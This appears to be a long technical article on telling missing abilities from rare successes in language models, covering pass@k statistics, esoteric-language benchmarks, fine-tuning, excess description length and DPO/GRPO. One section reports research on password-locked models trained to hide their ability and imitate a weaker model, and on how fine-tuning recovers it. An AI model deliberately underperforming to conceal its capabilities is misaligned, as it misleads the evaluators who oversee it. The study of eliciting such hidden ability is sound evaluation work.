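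But some of the zeros in the study are not stable. In Unlambda, o4-mini went from 0% with one attempt to 1.2% with eight, although Sharma and Chopra write that wherever a model scored 0% with one attempt, it stayed at 0% across all eight. Qwen3-235B solved no Befunge-98 problems in the main experiment, which used one attempt at a temperature of 0.2, but solved three when it had eight attempts at 0.8. In Shakespeare, GPT-5.4 solved two problems in the main experiment but none in eight attempts at the higher temperature.

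### What zero successes rule out

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n failures. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts at one problem, all failed | Highest plausible p |
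|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Eight failures on one problem are therefore weak evidence about p. Even the 31% limit can't be relied on for every problem in a benchmark, because if p were 31% on all 80 problems, about four would show no success in eight attempts.

The standard formulas can make a zero look more certain than it is. Milletarì and Kundu note that when none of n attempts passes, the estimate of pass@k is 0 for every k up to n, and the usual estimate of its standard error is also 0.

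Sharma and Chopra give an upper limit of about 0.32 and call it far below the 89-point gap between Python and the esoteric languages. However, 0.32 is roughly the upper limit on the chance of solving a single problem after eight failures, whereas the gap is a difference between averages over 80 problems. A model with a 31% chance of solving a problem would be well above the 12.5% at which Wang and colleagues count it as capable.

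Pooling the attempts gives a much tighter limit. GPT-5.4 failed all 640 of its attempts in Whitespace, eight at each of 80 problems, so its average p over those problems is probably below 0.47%, even if p varies a great deal from problem to problem. The low-probability explanation is still possible, because if p were 0.47% on every problem, 500 attempts at each would solve about 90% of them.

The evidence for a ceiling is strongest above the Easy tier. The benchmark has 60 such problems, and five models each made eight attempts at every problem in five languages. None of the 12,000 attempts succeeded, which puts the average p below about 0.025%. Since pass@k can't exceed k times the average p, 100 attempts per problem would solve at most about 2.5% of these problems on average. This ceiling at 100 attempts doesn't rule out success with 10,000, and because it applies to the average, one model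 could do better than the others in one language.

These limits apply only to the 80 problems in the benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved none of them in Whitespace, but if they were a random sample of all problems of their kind, it might still solve up to 3.7% of such problems within eight attempts. Drawing more attempts at the same problems doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other problems. Milletarì and Kundu show this with simulated data for 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct value was 7.3.

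### Thousands of attempts

Brown and colleagues sampled far more attempts, although in Python. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma 2B model had a pass@1 of 0.02%. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it solved 7.1% of the problems. The model would have scored zero on a normal evaluation, which would not have detected this ability.

The result also shows that success rates were uneven across problems. If Gemma had a 0.02% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. For most of the problems it left unsolved, its chance must have been much lower than the average.

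Pythia, a family of eight models with up to 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less code. On the competition mathematics problems, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model solved 0.27% with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000. Pythia's programming result fits the missing-ability explanation for almost any practical number of attempts, while its mathematics result fits the low-probability explanation.

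Repeated sampling can also be cheap. Brown and colleagues tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from GitHub. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. With 250 attempts per issue, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 56%.

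Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured small success rates by sampling each problem until a model had succeeded once or twice, so they didn't have to draw the same huge number of attempts at every problem. If the first success comes on attempt 2,000, the estimated success rate is 1/2,000. If nothing had passed after a very large number of attempts, such as 100,000, they stopped. In models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, they found success rates of around 0.001% that ordinary tests would have recorded as zero, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

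Stopping at the first success saves computing power but biases the estimate of p, the probability that an attempt passes. If p is 0.1% and K is the number of attempts made, the estimate 1/K averages about 0.7%, because an early success produces a very high estimate. Waiting for the second success and using 1/(K − 1) removes the bias but takes about twice as many attempts.

### Predicting success beyond the attempts drawn

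Making thousands of attempts at every problem can take a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict the results from smaller samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a puzzle in the data of Brown and colleagues. For any single problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts, k, grows. But across a benchmark, the share of unsolved problems often shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for a constant b. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the share of unsolved problems.

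They found that the slow decline comes from problems with a tiny success rate p. As k grows, the model soon solves the problems with a high p, leaving those with a very low p. The exact pattern depends on how many problems have a p close to zero.

Their forecasting method uses this. With 100 attempts per problem, they can't distinguish a p of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, but they can count the problems that had no success. They fit a smooth distribution of success rates to this count and the others, then calculate pass@k for larger k. On simulated data, the method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of extending the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits a smooth distribution, but gives more of the attempts to harder problems.

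The smooth distribution makes it hard to tell the two explanations apart because it in effect assumes the low-probability explanation for the unsolved problems. It treats them as continuing the pattern of the solved ones, with a p that is low but above zero. If the model lacks an idiom that half the problems require, p is practically zero for those problems, and the forecast will be too high.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, without such an assumption, results from n attempts give only a range for what more attempts would solve. Let u be the expected share of problems with no success in n attempts. After a larger number of attempts k, the expected unsolved share can be anywhere from u^(k/n) to u. The low end applies if every problem has the same success probability p, and the high end applies if the model always solves some problems and never solves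 the others. For GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, u is about 91% after eight attempts. Ignoring sampling error, 80 attempts could therefore solve anywhere from 9% to 60% of the problems.

Taking the pass@1 score into account doesn't settle the matter. Two imaginary models could both match GPT-5.4's scores of about 5% with one attempt and 9% with eight:

- One has a 57% chance on each of seven problems and no chance on the other 73. It never gets past 9%.
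- The other always solves about 4.4% of the problems and has a 0.58% chance on each of the rest. It reaches 99% with 800 attempts.

GPT-5.4 failed all 480 attempts at problems above the Easy tier, which is evidence against the optimistic case. If the model had a chance on every problem, as that case assumes, it would fail all 480 only about 6% of the time. But a slightly lower success probability p on those problems would fit the data well, and the model would still solve most of them with a few thousand attempts.

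*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes predictions across many prompts instead of across many attempts at one prompt. It measures how likely each prompt is to produce a given behavior, takes the ten highest values and extends their trend to a larger number of prompts. Because the forecast depends on only ten values, it is sensitive to which prompts were in the original sample.

### Wrong programs that pass and right ones that fail

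All these calculations assume that a program that passes is correct, but a wrong program can pass if the tests are weak. One of EsoLang-Bench's Hard problems asks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The six test inputs are `()()`, `((()))`, `())(`, `(`, an empty string and `(()())`. A program that answers "no" if the last character is an opening parenthesis, and "yes" otherwise, passes all six, but it also answers "yes" for `)`, which is unbalanced. No model solved this problem, even though this shortcut would have passed.

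Lucky passes by wrong attempts matter more as researchers draw more attempts. If one wrong attempt in 1,000 passes by luck, 1,000 wrong attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. PyLang would be especially vulnerable in a large sampling experiment because it has few test cases per problem. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses at most 32 attempts, partly on the grounds that more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck. Hu and colleagues removed items with easily guessed answers, such as films whose titles are common words like "it".

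Few correct answers seem to be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems and found that more than 90% of it was valid. On the five hardest problems, where at most 10% of attempts had succeeded, 11 of 15 solutions were sound and one was not. The other three were for a problem with a mistake in the answer key.

Errors in the tests can also make a correct program fail. Of 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs but the tests accept only one, and some of the test inputs break the problem's rules. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. Llama 3 70B failed 10,000 times on a grade-school problem with a mistake in its answer key, but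 found the expected answer to every other grade-school problem in the sample.

The zero in Whitespace may partly have a similar cause. Sharma and Chopra report that models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told not to. They say the interpreter rejected these programs at the first visible character. But they also describe visible characters as having no effect in Whitespace, so a standard interpreter would skip them. Most of the programs would probably still have failed, because the spaces and line breaks in an English sentence count as commands. Rerunning them with the visible characters removed would show whether any contained a working program.

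### Changing the temperature and the prompt

Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. The higher temperature makes it less likely that all 100 attempts repeat the same mistake. Sharma and Chopra tried only one temperature in their eight-attempt test, so another setting might have given a higher pass@8.

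Repeated attempts also waste effort on checking. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) drew a large pool of attempts and checked them in an order that favored variety, measured by the model's internal activity. For a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, this made checking more than 50% more efficient on several sets of problems, including the Python problems of MBPP+. The method doesn't reduce the computing power needed to generate the attempts. It would help most where a human expert has to review each program, and least for PyLang or Brainfuck, where running the tests takes almost no effort.

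The formula for pass@k still holds when attempts are similar, because two draws can be statistically independent and still produce nearly the same program, just as two rolls of a loaded die often match. Sampling is limited because all the attempts come from one prompt. If that prompt leads the model to the wrong approach 99.9% of the time, more draws will mostly repeat it.

Changing the prompt can help as much as sampling several more attempts. When Sharma and Chopra added three solved examples to the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved seven Befunge-98 problems with one attempt per problem, as many as it had solved with eight attempts per problem and no examples.

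## Training on examples of the language

Researchers can also train a model on solved examples instead of putting them in the prompt. If the model's score improves after this supervised fine-tuning, either explanation for its earlier failure could still be right. The examples may have elicited an ability it already had, for instance by making it favor `while` loops over `for` loops, or they may have taught it something new, such as how to turn the characters "42" into a number.

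The number and content of the examples are better evidence than the final score of whether the model learned a new skill or already had it. Ten short solutions can't contain much of a skill, so if the model succeeds after training on ten, it probably had most of the skill already. Training is more likely to have taught the skill if the model needs thousands of examples, or if it improves only at tasks that the examples demonstrate.

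### PyLang after 2,250 solutions

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues trained each Qwen3 model for three passes over the 2,250 PyLang solutions. They tested the model after each pass and reported the best of the three results.

After training, the share of answers that were not valid PyLang fell from at least 77% to 4.5% for the 4B model, 4.2% for the 8B model and 2.5% for the 32B model. The models solved 36.1%, 38.6% and 47.2% of the test problems. The 32B score is about the same as that of Claude Sonnet 4 with the interpreter and sample code in its prompt. However, the copies trained on Python solutions to the same problems solved 47.7%, 57.4% and 63.6%, or 11.6 to 18.8 percentage points more.

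The Python copies scored 0, 4.6 and 9.6 points higher in Python than the untrained models, which measures how much practice at contest problems helped. The PyLang copies gained 36 to 40 points in PyLang from the same problems, so most of that gain must have come from seeing PyLang code.

The PyLang-trained 8B model had a perplexity of 1.10 on its own programs. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also scored those programs with two other versions of the model. The untrained model had a perplexity of 1.50 and the Python-trained copy 1.44, so training on Python solutions had barely made PyLang code more predictable.

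The 8B model went from 0% to 53.5% on the MBPP tasks, although the training set contained none of them, so the models did not just memorize contest solutions. They almost certainly relied on programming skill from their earlier training, since 2,250 examples are unlikely to have taught any of them to solve contest problems from nothing. It is unclear whether they already had the ability to express their methods in PyLang.

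To test whether training examples teach the language or supply whole routines, researchers could remove every solution that sorts an array, then ask the trained model to sort one. If the model succeeded, it must have built the routine from simpler parts of the language and what it had learned about sorting elsewhere. If it failed until the training set included sorting examples, those examples were probably supplying the routine.

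### The same problems in different forms

The training method might also have limited the scores. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tried three alternatives to training the model to write a program directly from a problem.

In the multi-task version, each problem became three exercises. The model had to describe a method in words, turn such a description into code, and write code directly from the problem. This made 6,750 exercises per language.

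Infilling trains the model to supply a missing piece of a program. The researchers reasoned that this would help if the model had trouble with the structure of PyLang programs, such as nested blocks.

The last method, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), adds a training goal for the model's internal representations. Roughly, the model represents the problem and its solution as lists of numbers, and training makes it better at predicting one list from the other. This would help if those representations were too shallow.

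The table gives the share of problems solved in PyLang, followed by the share solved in Python:

| Training | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% / 47.7% | 0.0% / 52.8% | 7.4% / 54.0% |
| Problem to code | 36.1% / 47.7% | 38.6% / 57.4% | 47.2% / 63.6% |
| Multi-task | 35.5% / 44.3% | 38.9% / 43.8% | 50.6% / 52.0% |
| Infilling and problem to code | 35.8% / 45.2% | 38.4% / 49.4% | 49.4% / 64.2% |
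| JEPA on the multi-task data | 33.5% / 43.8% | 39.5% / 48.3% | not reported |

Multi-task training narrowed the 32B model's gap between the languages to 1.4 points, mostly because its Python score fell by 11.6 points, while its PyLang score rose by 3.4. The Python score ended up below the untrained model's, partly because 9.1% of the Python answers now had syntax errors, up from 0.3%. The PyLang gain amounts to 12 problems out of 352 and could be due to chance.

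Infilling reduced the 32B model's remaining syntax errors in PyLang from 2.5% to 1.1%, but had little effect on the number of problems solved.

The paper's comparison for JEPA is misleading. It reports that the 8B model's Python score fell from 57.4% to 48.3%, but the 57.4% comes from the copy trained only to go from problem to code. Compared with the copy trained on the same multi-task data without JEPA, which scored 43.8% on Python, JEPA raised the Python score by 4.5 points and the PyLang score by 0.6. The researchers conclude that poor internal representations are not the bottleneck. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one method, which may have failed to improve the representations.

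A 2024 forum post, *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation*, argues that fine-tuning results can depend on how the data are formatted. The Python scores illustrate this, since the same problems produced 63.6% in one format and 52.0% in another. The PyLang scores vary much less. For the 8B model, they differ by only 1.1 points across all four methods.

This suggests that rearranging the same material would not help much. More material might, but the researchers report results for only one size of training set, 2,250 solutions. Their results therefore don't show whether the models would have kept improving with 5,000 solutions, or how well a model would have done with only ten.

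### More kinds of help for Gleam and MoonBit

Giagnorio and colleagues collected code from 2,159 repositories in Gleam and 262 in MoonBit, and removed files that overlapped with their test problems. They used this code and the languages' documentation in four ways:

- **Few-shot prompting** put five functions in the prompt, chosen because their descriptions resembled the problem.
- **Retrieval** put documentation in the prompt. A small model planned a solution, looked up each step in the documentation and summarized what it found.
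- **Fine-tuning** used functions paired with descriptions, 13,534 in Gleam and 2,444 in MoonBit.
- **Further pretraining** had the model predict each next token in whole code files and in the documentation, the same exercise that makes up most of a model's original training.

Further pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers therefore applied it to base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The assistant versions are called instruct models.

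They also tested a manual that covered everything a model would need to know about the language to solve the test problems. No company could write such a manual in advance, because writing it requires knowing the problems. Results with the manual roughly indicate the most that information in a prompt could achieve.

For Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the share of problems solved in one attempt on McEval-Hard, the most difficult set, was:

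| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| Manual written for the test problems | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining of the base model | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pretraining plus instruction-following weights | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The untrained models may have failed simply because they lacked documentation, so testing a model with the manual helps to decide between the two explanations. Even with the manual, which contained the relevant rules, the model failed more than 98% of the time on the hard Gleam problems. On the easier HumanEval and MBPP sets, it succeeded 15.6% and 25.1% of the time in Gleam. Knowing the rules evidently helped with short tasks, but longer ones required something more that the model gained from training.

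Further pretraining beat fine-tuning by a wide margin. It also used far more text, about 28 million tokens of Gleam compared with 3.6 million, and 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit compared with 0.5 million. Being able to use more text is an advantage of further pretraining, because most code comes without the descriptions this kind of fine-tuning needs. But the two methods also started from different versions of the model, so the experiment doesn't show which would work better with equal amounts of text.

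The researchers give about 15% as the typical score on the hard set after further pretraining, which is roughly the average of four quite different results. Two are in the table, and the other two are from the smaller Qwen3 8B, which scored 4.4% in Gleam and 19.9% in MoonBit.

The number of training examples alone is a poor guide to how well a model will learn a language. Fine-tuning on 13,534 Gleam functions brought Qwen 2.5 Coder to only 3.0%, while 2,250 PyLang solutions brought Qwen3 32B to 47.2%. The test problems and training methods differed, but PyLang also has just one built-in function, and most of its test problems resemble the training examples. Gleam has a type system and a standard library, and its training examples came from public repositories, where people write code for their own needs. MoonBit had less training text than Gleam and still gave better results, possibly because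 it is closer to languages the models already knew. Its function definitions, for example, look much like Rust's.

### Adding the ability to follow instructions

The last row of the table comes from a trick with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers started with three versions of one model: the base model, the instruct model that its developer had made from it, and the base model after further pretraining on Gleam. They calculated:

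new weights = Gleam weights + (instruct weights − base weights)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruct model and 0.46 after pretraining on Gleam. Instruction training raised it by 0.03, so the new model gets 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49. Repeating this calculation for every weight produces a model that knows some Gleam and follows instructions. The calculation requires no further training and can run on an ordinary processor, but all three versions must have the same size and architecture.

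With this step, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B scored 26.1% in Gleam and 32.6% in MoonBit on the hard problems. These scores are close to what the instruct version of the same model gets without any help in established but less common languages, such as Haskell (31.6%) and Racket (33.0%). The instruct version scores 70.6% in Python.

Qwen3 8B improved even more in Gleam, from 4.4% to 22.3%, without seeing any more Gleam code. The instruction training probably didn't supply knowledge of Gleam, because the larger instruct models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested solved less than 1% of the hard Gleam problems. Apparently, the further pretraining had taught the 8B model more Gleam than its 4.4% score reflected, and the added weights let it use that knowledge.

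Another possible reason for the improvement is that the added weights made the model better at solving problems in general, since the instruct version of Qwen3 reasons before it answers. Either way, the model's score after pretraining underestimated what it could do in Gleam once it had the other skills the task required. Its score on the hard MoonBit problems stayed just under 20% after the same step.

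### Measuring how much a model learned

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to quantify the difference between teaching and elicitation. Excess description length (EDL) measures, in bits, how much useful information a model takes from its training examples.

The method begins with the cost of each example, which depends on how well the model predicts the correct answer just before training on it. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. Adding up the costs over the first pass through the training set gives the amount of information in the answers, as measured by the model itself. Some of this is noise that would not help with new problems. To remove it, the researchers subtract what the same number of new examples would cost after training has finished:

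EDL = (cost of example 1 + … + cost of example n) − n × (average cost of a new example after training)

Suppose four training examples take 10, 6, 3 and 3 bits to encode, and a new example takes 2 bits on average after training. The EDL is then (10 + 6 + 3 + 3) − (4 × 2) = 14 bits. If the answers are random, the model may memorize them, but new examples still take as many bits as before training, so the EDL is about zero.

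In one of the paper's toy cases, which illustrates elicitation, a model can respond to a question in eight ways and assigns them equal probability. If each way would lead to a different answer, the first example shows which one the researchers want and provides three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. Further examples add none. The total is three bits whether the training set has one example or 1,000, so the average per example falls as the set grows.

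In another toy case, which resembles teaching, a model has to learn 50 separate facts, and each example reveals one of them at random. An example takes 10 bits to encode if its fact is new to the model and none otherwise. As the number of examples grows, the average EDL per example rises and then falls. It is about 0.5 bits after five examples, because the model still doesn't know about 90% of the facts and so predicts new examples hardly any better than before. It is 3 bits after 90 examples and back to 0.5 after 1,000, because most of the 1,000 repeat something the model already knows.

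To see this pattern, researchers need to train on sets of several sizes and compare the results. In the second toy case, the average is the same at five examples as at 1,000. The total should also be small relative to the improvement if training elicits an ability, and large if it teaches one.

Donoway and colleagues preview experiments in which models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families followed these patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before training it on a task that required that skill. Training on the task then looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026), which uses the same measure, reports that when a model already has the ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of its best performance.

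A related approach limits how many weights training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can store at most 200 bytes, or about 200 characters of code. That is hardly enough to store a new language, so a large improvement in PyLang from training 100 weights would be strong evidence of elicitation. Recovering 95% of the improvement took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. Ten thousand could hold 20 kilobytes, perhaps enough for PyLang's rules and common idioms, so the same improvement from training that many would be weaker evidence.

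### What the measure could show about PyLang

There appears to be no published measurement of EDL for PyLang or any other programming language. The existing results leave a very wide range of possible values. The fall in perplexity from 1.50 to 1.10 corresponds to a saving of 0.45 bits per token, or about 134 bits for a 300-token program. If the 8B model learned nearly everything from its first ten solutions, the EDL would be at most about 1,300 bits. If it improved only near the end of the 2,250 solutions, the EDL would be close to 300,000 bits. (These figures are only a rough guide, because the perplexities come from programs that the trained model wrote itself.)

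To narrow this down, researchers could train on 10, 100, 1,000 and 2,250 solutions and record the model's loss on each solution the first time it appears in training. Training software already calculates this loss, so the experiment would need little beyond the extra training runs.

The result would be harder to interpret. Donoway and colleagues warn that models often learn the format of an answer before the skill being tested, which can distort the pattern at small sizes. They recommend counting only the tokens of the answer, but in a PyLang program the format and the answer are mixed. A semicolon is mostly format, while the line that advances a loop counter is part of the solution. The long passages for reading input fall in between, because they are nearly identical across programs but still have to be correct.

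EDL also depends on the training method, so a comparison between PyLang and Python would have to use the same settings for both. A model that memorized useful code fragments could have the same EDL as one that learned the language's rules, so EDL doesn't show how the model improved. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning so far.

### When researchers know the ability is there

Another approach is to hide an ability and see how much training it takes to bring it back. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform at full ability only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. For code, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good solutions, without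 the password.

Training on a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one type of problem also tended to restore performance on others. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues later compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities and found that fine-tuning worked best.

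After training on 2,250 PyLang solutions, the Qwen3 models still wrote PyLang less well than Python. This is evidence that they lacked the ability to write it equally well before training, because if they had it, a handful of solutions should have been enough to close the gap.

But the comparison is limited because researchers can measure exactly how well a locked model can perform by giving it the password, and there is no such benchmark for PyLang. The Python score is too high a target because PyLang programs are several times longer. Hidden abilities may also be easier to recover in locked models than in ordinary ones, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the tasks well shortly before hiding the ability. In a small experiment with models that had learned the locked behavior from the start, recovery took two to four times as many examples.

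Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out the full ability of a model that certainly has it. In one task, the locked model had to explain the mistake in a piece of code. Fine-tuning on good reference explanations helped, but the model still did far worse than it did with the password, however many examples the researchers used. They suggest that it had trouble imitating the style of the references. On several tasks, performance also levelled off below the model's best when the researchers fine-tuned it on a weaker model's solutions, many of which were wrong.

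The gap almost disappeared when the examples came from the strong model whose behavior the researchers had hidden. The PyLang models may have had a similar problem if the supplied solutions differed from the programs they would naturally write. Training them on their own successful programs would avoid it.

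## Preference tuning as a test of the low-probability explanation

Preference tuning can use programs that the model wrote itself. Researchers sample several attempts from the model at each training problem, run the tests, and train the model to favor the attempts that passed over the ones that failed. The only correct programs used at this stage are ones the model produced.

This makes preference tuning a natural test of the low-probability explanation. If a model writes a correct PyLang program on one attempt in five, training that favors passing programs should raise its pass@1 sharply, but there are no passing programs to favor if the model never writes one.

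In theory, the gain could be enormous. Preference tuning usually aims to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, where a number β sets the size of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the ideal solution, which multiplies each program's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and β is 0.1, the probability of a passing program relative to a failing one rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability p of a correct program would then rise from 1% to 99.6%, or from 0.1% to 96%. Real training falls far short of this, but the goal itself allows large improvements.

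Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tried direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on PyLang. They call both methods preference tuning, although GRPO is also a form of reinforcement learning.

### How DPO uses a pair

DPO trains on fixed pairs, each with a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻ for the same problem. For code, y⁺ can be a program that passed the tests and y⁻ one that failed. The loss, which training tries to make small, is:

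loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y⁺) is the probability that the current model assigns to the passing program, and π₀(y⁺) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. Their ratio measures how much training has changed that probability. The second ratio does the same for the failing program. The margin is the logarithm of the first ratio minus the logarithm of the second, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns β times the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

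Before training, both ratios are 1, the margin is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the passing program's probability and halves the failing program's. The margin becomes log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

The loss would be the same if the probability of the passing program had halved while that of the failing program had dropped to an eighth. DPO rewards the model for raising the probability of the passing program relative to that of the failing one, and this ratio can grow while both programs become less likely.

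Each pair also has a weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs the model doesn't yet separate well. With β = 0.1, the weight drops to 0.05 only once the ratio between the two probabilities has changed by a factor of about 6 trillion. For programs of 300 tokens, that is a change of roughly 10% per token. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could cause a model's output to degenerate.

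### How GRPO compares attempts

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no fixed pairs. Instead, it compares the rewards of a group of new attempts at one problem and calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

An update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. The method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes distance from the starting model.

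Suppose one of eight attempts passes and earns a reward of 1, while the other seven earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the passing attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If four of the eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success therefore has more influence than a common one, but only if it turns up. When all eight attempts fail with a reward of 0, every advantage is 0. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.)

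Giving partial credit changes this. Suppose a problem has two tests, and two of the eight attempts pass one test each while the others pass none. Those two attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58, so the model learns from a problem it has never solved. What it learns may not be useful, because a program that prints "NO" without reading its input could earn half the reward on a yes-or-no problem.

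### How many problems supply a pair

For DPO, a problem is useful only if the attempts include at least one success and one failure. With eight independent attempts, the chance that all pass is p⁸ and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)⁸, so:

chance of a pair = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If p were the same on all 2,250 PyLang training problems, the number of usable ones would be:

| Correct-program probability p | Chance that a problem supplies a pair | Expected number of usable problems |
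|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 2,232 |
| 30% | 94% | 2,120 |
| 10% | 57% | 1,281 |
| 1% | 8% | 174 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2 |

The low-probability explanation matters most for problems where the chance of a correct attempt, p, is 1% or less, because a single attempt at these looks like complete inability. Eight attempts will produce no correct answer for most of these problems, which are then dropped from DPO training. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO has no mechanism for making a good response more likely if it is absent from the preference pairs.

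That is a little too strict for code. A passing program for an easy problem may contain a correct routine for reading numbers, and making that routine more likely can help with a harder problem that had no preference pairs. But it does mean DPO works best where p is already fairly high.

Low yields also occur in familiar languages. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), a model wrote both solutions and tests, and only 45% of the examples in the first round had a solution that passed all the generated tests. The researchers also tried pairs in which the better program only had to pass more tests than the worse one, but they kept the requirement that it pass every test. KTO, a related method, labels each program as good or bad separately. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that KTO can therefore use failures that have no successful counterpart.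 These failures would show a PyLang model what to avoid, but they wouldn't give it a working program to favor.

### DPO and GRPO in PyLang

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues applied preference tuning to the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models that they had already fine-tuned to produce code from a problem. They didn't apply it to the 32B model.

For DPO, they drew eight programs per training problem at a temperature of 0.7 and paired programs that passed with programs that failed. This produced 4,400 pairs, on which they trained for four passes with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. (The learning rate sets the size of each update.)

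For GRPO, the researchers used 1,000 of the training problems, again for four passes with eight attempts at a time, a temperature of 0.7 and β = 0.1. The learning rate was four times that used for DPO. Fully correct PyLang programs were rare, so they set the reward to the share of tests passed to let the model learn from partial successes too.

They did the same in Python. The table gives the share of the 352 test problems that each model solved:

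| Model and language | Fine-tuned only | Then DPO | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, PyLang | 36.1% | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| 4B, Python | 47.7% | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| 8B, PyLang | 38.6% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| 8B, Python | 57.4% | 61.9% | 60.2% |

Neither method produced the sharp rise in PyLang scores that the low-probability explanation might suggest. Python scores mostly rose more. With DPO, the gap between the languages grew from 11.6 to 19.3 points for the 4B model and from 18.8 to 22.1 for the 8B model.

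Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues explain the difference by how often each model succeeds. They write that preference tuning "can only upweight correct solutions that already exist" in what the model samples. The Python models often write correct programs, so they have many to learn from, while the PyLang models write fewer.

This explanation leaves the original hypothesis largely untested. The hypothesis was that the model gives correct code too little probability, but the method used to test it works only if that probability is high enough for correct code to appear in a handful of attempts. If the probability is 0.1% on many of the problems that the model fails, the hypothesis is true, but the method will still do very little.

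A lower average success rate in PyLang also wouldn't be enough to make pairs much scarcer there. If the 8B model had a 38.6% chance of success on every PyLang problem and a 57.4% chance on every Python problem, about 98% of the problems would supply a pair in PyLang and 99% in Python. Pairs would be much scarcer in PyLang only if the failures were concentrated on problems the model almost never solves. The paper doesn't report how many problems supplied pairs. It gives one figure, 4,400 pairs, without a breakdown by language or model size. If each language had that many, the number of pairs can't explain why DPO helped Python more.

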